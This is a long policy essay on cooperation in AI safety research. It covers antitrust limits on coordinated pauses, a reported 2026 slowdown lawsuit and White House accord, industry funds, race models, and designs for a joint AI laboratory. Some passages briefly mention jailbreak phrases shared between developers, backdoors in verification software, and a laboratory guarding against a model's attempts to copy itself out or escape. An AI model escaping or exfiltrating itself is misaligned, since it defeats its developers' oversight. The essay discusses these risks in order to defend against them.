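Felstead compares several versions of a pause, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. A pause carries little legal risk if each company decides alone under public pressure, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal pact carries the most risk. As a compromise, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

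Firm commitments, shared notices, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause work better, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an agreement. A company that pauses alone avoids the legal risk but may lose its lead.

Legislation would remove most of this problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A government that joined the release ban could pass a law requiring the delay that the five can't safely promise one another. It wouldn't have to exempt them from competition law in general, and the law would also bind developers that had refused to join a private pact.

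Clearer official guidance might be enough for research. In December 2024, American agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed a safe harbour for research by companies with up to 25 per cent of the market, but the leading developers together would probably exceed that share.

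In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that uncertainty about competition law already discourages useful work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well, so the example doesn't show how much research competition law prevents.

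### A call to slow down

The legal question became a public dispute in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to co-ordinate a slower pace of development for safety. He thought the American government should mediate or at least enable the talks, and would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

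They may have had different conversations in mind. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. The claim that no waiver is needed is plausible for talks about how to detect a dangerous model, but much less plausible for talks about when to release one.

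The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the two together could protect incumbents from new rivals. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, made a similar complaint. Ferguson isn't against all guidance, though, as he opposed the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in 2024.

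On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports. The Accord isn't legally enforceable and leaves open whether these steps should later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

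Each company carries out most of these duties by itself. The shared part is a promise to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies didn't choose a common auditor or testing method. The four layers of control also include no joint research budget.

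Trump's signature doesn't make the meetings immune from competition law. Customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of what the companies are doing. The research act protects organisations that develop standards through an open process, but its definition of those organisations excludes the companies that take part in them. The six companies can probably discuss how to test for hacking ability without much risk, but the Accord would not be a sufficient defence if they started comparing launch dates.

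*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had also sought broader protection, asking Congress and federal regulators for an exemption wide enough to allow a co-ordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

Four paying AI subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They want to represent paying customers nationwide.

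Much of the alleged evidence is public. The plaintiffs allege that the companies co-ordinated largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers called on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to an agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

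The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. Executives can publicly endorse an idea without promising one another to carry it out, and asking the government for a rule is different from making a private pact. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search products would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may have to identify models or improvements that they would have received sooner.

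Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate it. That ruling was procedural and doesn't establish that the companies agreed to anything.

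Four days earlier, non-profit groups had asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the disasters their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). SpaceXAI and three of the other developers therefore faced claims both for slowing down together and for failing to stop.

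### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members have not agreed to limit what they develop or sell.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. For example, if one company finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try it on theirs. The warning doesn't need to include a price or a release date, so the antitrust risk is fairly low. The exchanges are confidential, so the public can't judge how well the agreement works.

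The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. It started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. In late 2025 it announced about $5 million for eleven projects on subjects such as biological risks, cybersecurity and AI agent testing.

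The fund shows that competitors can finance safety research without a treaty or a government partner. But its initial sum was less than a third of the Alignment Project's total, although its donors include some of the richest companies in the world and could have paid far more. Free riding is a more likely reason for the shortfall than competition law, since grants to outside scientists are among the legally safest things rivals can fund together.

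### What happened when chip makers shared research

SEMATECH was a much larger research venture among rivals. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Until 1996, the US Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

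The companies first planned to develop manufacturing methods together. They were reluctant to reveal their best techniques, so SEMATECH turned to the suppliers that made their equipment. Every member needed better machines and could still design its own chips. Likewise, all AI developers can use a test suite without revealing how they train their models.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending by SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip makers. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent. They thought the members had probably stopped paying separately for the same work. That could be efficient, but it weakened the case for government funding, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to do so without a subsidy. American chip makers regained the lead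 in world sales in the early 1990s, but demand for personal computers also helped them, so we can't tell from their recovery what SEMATECH achieved.

A joint AI programme could crowd out its members' own safety research in the same way. Little would be lost if five companies had been writing nearly identical hacking tests. But if each had been trying a different way to detect deception in a model, merging the teams could reduce five approaches to one.

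### Would companies pay for harmless questions?

Critics worry that companies will fund research that looks responsible but can't threaten their products. American tobacco firms did something like this from the 1950s. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on outside research, some of it respectable work on the biology of cancer, while denying there was proof that smoking caused the disease. Company funding can also bias a study's results, not just its choice of subject. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical-device studies found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others.

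The AI Safety Fund's research subjects don't fit the simplest version of this worry, since a study showing that a model helps people make biological weapons would be very unwelcome to its developer. But donors may be less eager to fund research on whether developers ignore their own test results or protect their model weights badly. We can't tell from the list of grants, because it doesn't include proposals that the fund rejected or that researchers chose not to submit.

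The companies' best defence is that they control access to their models. An outside team can test a public product, but it can't study an unreleased model or examine how a fault developed during training unless the developer gives it access. Baines and colleagues faced this limit when they tested midtraining on public models. A fund with no ties to industry might be free to choose any research question but lack the access needed to answer it.

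This argument strongly supports involving developers but gives little support for letting them choose the research questions. They could supply money and access while a panel without company employees selected the projects. Researchers would also need the right to publish unfavourable results, perhaps after a short delay to fix a security hole. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project left project selection to others but did not itself give researchers access to unreleased models.

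Developers could still influence the research by giving researchers access only to their safer models, or by excluding a team that had embarrassed them. Competition law gives a single company wide freedom to refuse access, but companies that jointly excluded a critical evaluator might face a boycott claim. Governments can also reduce developers' control over access. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

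## Would shared safety research reduce the danger of competition or add to it?

Even if competition law lets developers pool their safety research and someone funds it, the results could make a race between developers, or between states, more dangerous. Some safety research also makes models more capable or reveals secrets, which helps rivals. When research does make development safer, developers may respond by going faster.

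Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have both reduced the danger of competition and added to it. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers worked on it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success from late 2022 intensified the competition. Other companies could copy the method because it was published. Nobody can tell how fast the industry would have moved without it.

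### What a rival could learn

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might advance what the world's best AI systems can do. It might help a country that is behind catch up, even if the best systems don't improve. Scientists might have to disclose other national secrets. For instance, to study whether a model could attack their country's computer networks, they might have to reveal how those networks are protected. A partner might also use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides will use.

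The table summarises how these risks apply to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see too much, or one side builds in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Better |
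| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | Worse |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Testers reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities | Worse |

Verification is well suited to shared research because it mostly confirms something the other side has already claimed. If China states how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for checking the figure doesn't make anyone's model better. Protocols are also well suited because they mostly record what all the participants already know.

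Evaluators try to find out the most a model can do, and the methods they use can improve its performance. Language models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it.

Bucknall and colleagues found exceptions in every area. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how the building is guarded. A country that helps write verification software could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply, so the researchers suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Evaluation is much less sensitive when it concerns false or biased answers rather than cyberattacks. The exact subject of a project therefore matters more than the area it belongs to.

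The ranking rests on expert judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to compare the benefits of the four areas. Evaluation could be riskier than writing protocols and still be more worthwhile. Some of the knowledge already crosses borders. Since 2017, American authors of AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although they write most of their papers without foreign partners.

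### What allied institutes would keep to themselves

Sharing is easier among the AI safety institutes, whose international network doesn't include China. Even there, Thurnherr (*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, 2025) advises the British and American institutes to withhold some information. Under her test, they would consider whether the information might belong to a company and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

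If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the material by default. Testing standards, definitions of incidents, software for running tests, and advice on how to set up an institute all fall into this group. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and early research results. They should normally not share unreleased models or reports of cyberattacks on developers with the network, though they might share them with one trusted ally.

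Whether an institute should share a test result can change when the model is released. Before the release, Thurnherr would keep the result out of the network, because a leak could help the company's competitors and the company might stop co-operating with the institute. After the release, the institute could consider sharing it. But other governments would most like to know about a dangerous model before its release, when they could still prepare for it.

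Thurnherr also thinks the institutes should duplicate some research, so that they don't all miss the same fault.

### A precedent from nuclear testing

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty didn't take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The strength of an explosion's seismic waves depends on the surrounding rock as well as the bomb, and the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan was different from the rock at the American site in Nevada.

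The two governments tested their measuring methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to use a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed as it spread, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements. In 1990 the governments agreed on new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December.

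Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where co-operation between rivals helped arms control. It also fits their argument about verification, since measuring the size of an explosion taught neither side how to build a better bomb. But the limit had existed on paper for fourteen years, and both governments had said they would respect it. Relations had also improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev. The experiment made an agreed limit easier to check, but it doesn't show that joint research would persuade unwilling governments to accept one.

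In an AI version, each country might train a small model with a known amount of computing power while the other's scientists tried to measure that amount. The scientists would probably need instruments close to the chips, or records from the chips, so each host would have to decide in advance what the visitors could see. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, handled a similar problem by allowing only approved cameras and other sensors with a fixed resolution.

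### When safer methods lead to faster development

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the protection the brakes offer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a disaster equals k times the speed of development, where k measures how dangerous the methods are.

| Situation | k | Speed | Chance of disaster |
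|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.02 | 5 | 10% |
| Safer methods, same speed | 0.01 | 5 | 5% |
| Safer methods, somewhat faster | 0.01 | 8 | 8% |
| Safer methods, much faster | 0.01 | 12 | 12% |

The research halves k, the risk per unit of speed, so it lowers the total risk as long as speed less than doubles. If developers speed up from 5 to 8, the risk falls by two percentage points instead of the five it would have fallen at the original speed. If they speed up to 12, the risk is higher than it was before the research.

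Developers can also be wrong about k. If they believe a new method has halved k and speed up to 8, but the method has changed nothing, the real risk is 16 per cent. Research that exposes a weak method can therefore slow developers down. The midtraining study that the Alignment Project helped to fund is an example.

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and other researchers have studied the problem with formal models. One model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains in plain language, treats safety and performance as a trade-off. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually still do some good even if people respond by taking more risks. AI developers have stronger reasons to take more risks, because they are competing, much of the harm would fall on other people, and regulation may be absent. Competition can then cancel the whole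 benefit of a safety discovery.

The exception is a developer that is already going about as fast as it can. It can't easily turn extra safety into extra performance, so the research reduces risk. Small safety improvements therefore help most when developers are reckless. Careful developers have room to speed up, so only large improvements are sure to help in their case. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety discovery can even raise the total risk in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

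### A race in which safety research backfires

A net increase in risk features more prominently in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In their model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, which they learn about in three stages. Each state has a fixed chance of moving up a stage in every round. A state at the third stage can deploy the technology without risk. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the second stage, deploy a weaker and safer one. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

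In one numerical example, one state is a stage ahead, losing is only 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, and the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. In one stable outcome, both states wait, and if the state behind catches up, they deploy only the safer version. Under the model's rules, the race ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time.

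Now suppose safety research cuts the 21 per cent to 16. Waiting is no longer stable, because each deployment is now safe enough to make recklessness worthwhile. Both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the race ends in disaster about 17 per cent of the time.

The result depends on how much the states mind losing, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Bitter rivals may already be deploying the most dangerous version, so making it safer only helps. Less hostile states are more likely to respond to a small safety improvement by giving up their caution. The draft therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose that one. But waiting can also do harm if the states deploy the technology in the meantime without the improvement.

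In the same model, helping a rival catch up can sometimes reduce the danger. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough for it to have a chance of winning, the laggard gambles. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the shared risk falls. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. The title of a July 2026 paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, describes an experimental result consistent with the laggard's gambling.

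### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

Joint testing can reveal how far apart two competitors are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model the effect of this knowledge. Each of two states starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The rest is its performance, which determines its chance of winning. In the basic version of the model, only the winner deploys the technology and can cause a disaster.

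When states know each other's capabilities, the race between them can become safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety, because cutting them won't help it win. Two states that learn they are nearly equal may abandon almost all precautions. In the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader's chance of deploying safely equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead is certain to deploy safely. Its chance of doing so falls to 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45 and to 10 per cent with a lead of 0.09.

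Openness is safer than secrecy when winning depends more on luck. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer if a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and secrecy is safer if it gives more. Emery-Xu and colleagues think small leads matter least early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

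They give an example of harmful secrecy from the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have slowed that race.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer, while Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race can be most dangerous when rivals know they are closely matched. The models make different assumptions about time. In the first, states can wait and learn, and a laggard that catches up has learned how to use the technology more safely. In the second, capabilities are fixed and states choose only once, so a state in a close race can improve its chances only by giving up safety. AI developers can both learn over time and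 give up safety to get ahead, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

### Which dangers the research removes

The answer also depends on which part of the risk the research reduces. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms keep facing danger from the technology they already have, even after they stop developing it. A firm stops when the next step would raise profits too little to justify the added danger. The minimum gain it requires is the added danger divided by the sum of the existing danger and the firm's discount rate, which measures how much less it values future profits.

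For example, suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, existing systems carry a 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster, and the next step adds 1 percentage point. Dividing the added risk by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk gives 10 per cent, so the firm stops if the step would raise its profits by less than that. If research halves both risks, the threshold falls to 6.7 per cent and the firm keeps going for smaller gains. If research cuts the existing risk from 5 to 1 per cent but leaves the added risk alone, the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent and the firm stops sooner because it has more to lose.

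A shared programme could use this idea when it chooses projects. Making systems already in use safer may encourage restraint, while making the next, larger system safer may encourage a firm to build it. Many techniques will do both, so the distinction won't always help. Choosing whom to fund is also difficult. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably promote safety when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

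### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

In some cases a leader can use sharing to prevent a race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries with the laggard if the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, and the leader no longer has to fear that the laggard will overtake it or cause an accident while trying. If either side breaks the bargain, the race begins.

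Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that stayed out would fall further behind each year, and once it was no longer a threat, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays the same, so the laggard can still resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

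If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any deal. When those benefits are larger and the final prize is very valuable, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather not share. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

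Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though other causes, such as American protection of its allies, also contributed. Civilian help can also aid weapons programs. India, which never joined the treaty, tested its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

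For AI, the bargain would require China, or whichever state was behind, to leave the most powerful systems to its rival. This is hard to imagine while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips instead of sharing them. The model also includes only two states and leaves out spending on safety. Its bargain slows the laggard while the leader goes on developing the dangerous technology alone. A smaller version might work between a leading state and countries that were never likely to build frontier models, though it would prevent less danger.

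### Does restraint need shared verification research?

States have restrained themselves without doing research together. Under the arms-control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and checked each other's compliance with their own satellites. Satellites can also find the largest data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

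A promise may mean little when outsiders can't see whether it is being kept. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while continuing a large secret weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax outbreak that began at one of the programme's laboratories, in Sverdlovsk. They also cite the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons because doing so would probably infect their own people. Self-interest can therefore discourage states from using such weapons even without verification, but it may not stop the dangerous research.

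Opinions differ on how far self-interest would restrain an AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them towards a moratorium. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that governments' incentives will continue to favour acceleration. A state that expects its rival to accelerate would want proof that the rival had paused before pausing itself.

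The case for joint verification research is strongest when an agreement limits training inside closed data centres. If American scientists develop the verification method alone, Chinese officials may suspect a backdoor, and American officials may suspect the same of a Chinese method. Neither country can gain the other's trust by spending more, so each needs the other to take part. Free riding is therefore less attractive than it is in alignment research.

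The method should reveal as little as possible beyond compliance. If inspectors also learned that the two countries' AI models were almost equally capable, both countries might cut corners on safety, judging by the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. An instrument that only showed whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit would avoid much of this danger, though each side would still learn something from the other's acceptance of the limit.

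### Does shared research need restraint?

Some shared research can lower risk whether or not anyone slows down. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, without asking for a limit on the Soviet arsenal in return. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the Americans could explain early versions without revealing sensitive information about their weapons, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. An AI counterpart might be a method for stopping a model from copying itself off its developer's computers.

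Research that protects people outside the AI companies is also less open to the objection. If a shared laboratory helps hospitals repair weaknesses in their networks, patients are safer however fast AI develops. Developers could still treat the better defences as a reason to release riskier models, but they would first have to notice the defences and trust them. The case for sharing research without restricting competition is also good when developers are already going as fast as they can, or when a discovery removes most of the danger at once.

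Much ordinary safety research falls between these cases, making it somewhat less dangerous to train or release a model. A limit on conduct would preserve the benefit of this research. In the invented example, developers held to a speed of 5 would keep the whole reduction in risk, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

A limit on risk works differently. If it allowed a 10 per cent chance of disaster, halving k would let developers double their speed to 10. The limit would keep the risk from rising to 12 per cent, but the research wouldn't make anyone safer. The release ban described at the start is closer to this kind of rule if its tests have a fixed pass mark, because better methods would help developers pass sooner. The ban's members would have to make the tests stricter as methods improved for the research to do more than bring releases forward.

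## What would a jointly funded AI safety institution look like?

A "CERN for AI" can mean anything from a research centre to the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has his own vision of one. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists choices the name leaves open, such as whether the project would replace the companies' work or run alongside it, and how it would commercialise its inventions. The outcomes could differ so much that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep using the term. The designs are easier to compare by what members would pool.

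| Design | What members pool | Does it build frontier models? | Restriction on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant fund | Money | No | None |
| Research institute | Researchers and a building | No | None |
| Secured laboratory | A protected site, computers and testers | Perhaps | In one version, they may not build the riskiest models |
| European frontier laboratory | Public money, chips and researchers | Yes | None |
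| Single developer | All work on the most advanced models | Yes | They must leave that work to the joint developer |

### A grant fund

A fund is the simplest of these to set up. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called for a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds", supported by states, philanthropists, companies and experts. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants.

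The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for the money to go to basic safety research and to verification methods that protect confidential information. With such methods, a government could check a developer's test results, or confirm that promised safeguards were in place, without learning the company's other secrets. Governments might later use similar methods to check one another's training runs.

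Membership could be broad, because the scientists wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay for the research so that it would stay independent. They also proposed several funds, so the United States and China could support different ones and agree only on what both would publish.

The scientists wanted the funds to reach "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but they named no sum. Philanthropists give about $1 to safety and security research for every $400 spent on making AI more capable, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). If a significant fraction meant a tenth, the funds would need about forty times what philanthropists give now.

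The Paris Peace Forum also warns that the field depends on a few funders, most of them American or British. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 also ended a research fund it had financed. That fund had committed some $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and its grant holders suddenly lost their support. A fund backed by several governments would be less vulnerable to such a collapse, though those governments might all cut their budgets in the same recession.

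IDAIS did not specify a voting rule. The paying governments could set the budget by a two-thirds majority, as CERN's members do, and let scientists choose the projects. An AI fund with rich and poor members could require separate majorities of donors and recipients, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does. Giving companies a similar voting bloc would be a mistake, because they could then stop research into their own products.

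Grant holders would need computing power as well as salaries. A model usually does better in hacking tests when the tester uses more computing power, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate the danger. The fund could buy computing time in bulk and distribute it with the grants.

Access to the companies' models would be harder to get. Developers give the best access to government institutes and a few approved evaluators, while other researchers depend on permission that a developer can withdraw. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to several companies' models so that researchers could compare them. A fund could also refuse donations from developers that keep their models closed to researchers. But a company that didn't want to donate would lose nothing by refusing access, and only a law could make it open its models to researchers.

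Secrecy would be a smaller problem, because the fund could publish nearly everything except test questions still in use and weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed. Researchers could own their inventions on condition that anyone may use them for safety work for free. That condition would go further than the licence that Alignment Project researchers give their funder.

A large fund might not find enough good projects to support. With $500 million a year and grants of about $600,000, the Alignment Project's average, it could pay for more than 800 projects annually. About that many applied to the Alignment Project, which rejected most of them. The fund would have to grow gradually, or spend much of its budget on computers and on training new researchers.

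### From a research institute to a secured laboratory

In 2021 an American government commission recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) laid out a plan for it, with a laboratory at an established university and an office to help researchers elsewhere work together. The plan concerned AI research in general and came out six months before ChatGPT. A university suited work that scientists expected to publish, but few campuses could protect a model that criminals or foreign spies wanted to steal.

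In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) of Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) take as their model the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists in sealed suits handle viruses such as Ebola. They look to these laboratories for operating rules and ways of making decisions. They also consider how an AI laboratory could prevent leaks and what it should do if it discovered a global threat.

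An AI laboratory run this way might keep its computers off the internet and check everything that staff carried in or out. It would have to guard against both thieves and the model's own attempts to escape. The comparison with viruses is limited, though, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the laboratory might not notice the theft for months.

Smallpox is a precedent for joint control of something dangerous. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer at a British medical school caught the virus, probably from a laboratory in the same building, and died. Countries other than the United States and Russia then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the 1980s only one laboratory in each of those two has officially kept the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both laboratories and reviews their research plans. Governments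 can therefore supervise the research jointly without sharing a laboratory, and AI negotiators might also find two inspected national sites easier to accept than one shared site.

A secured AI laboratory would need to include the countries whose companies own the most dangerous models, or it would have little to test. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, considers a leadership group for the existing network, with permanent seats for Britain and the United States and one to three rotating seats for others. It also notes that the United States and its allies may not want the Chinese government in the network, and suggests admitting specific Chinese participants as a compromise. A smaller role would probably not satisfy China if its companies had to hand over their models.

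A laboratory needs more dependable money than a fund does, because it has to keep its guards and security engineers even in years when contributions fall. Members could pay for the building in advance and commit to covering running costs for several years at a time. Contributing in cash would avoid ITER's dependence on members delivering components.

Members would also need different voting rules for budgets and emergencies. If it took a two-thirds majority to stop a dangerous experiment, the damage might be done before the delegates met. One safety officer could have the power to stop it, and a majority of members could decide whether to restart it. If restarting required unanimity, a government could protect its own companies by blocking further tests of their models.

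The laboratory's computers should be on site, since renting them from a cloud company would put the models outside the site's protection. Testing an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so the cost depends mostly on whether the laboratory also trains models.

Access to models might be the hardest point to negotiate. In a "black-box" test, the evaluator only sends the model questions and reads its answers, while in a "white-box" test they can also examine its weights and internal activity, and may retrain it. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that national institutes may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from their own jurisdictions. A joint laboratory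 would face the same restriction, but it could set up protected rooms in each developer's data centre and send its staff there, so that no copy of a model had to leave its home country.

Secrecy would be difficult even among members. If the laboratory found a model that could break into banks' computer systems, it would have to warn governments so they could protect their banks. But some governments might use a detailed warning to attack one another. The laboratory could instead tell all members which systems were vulnerable and how to repair them, and keep the attack method to itself.

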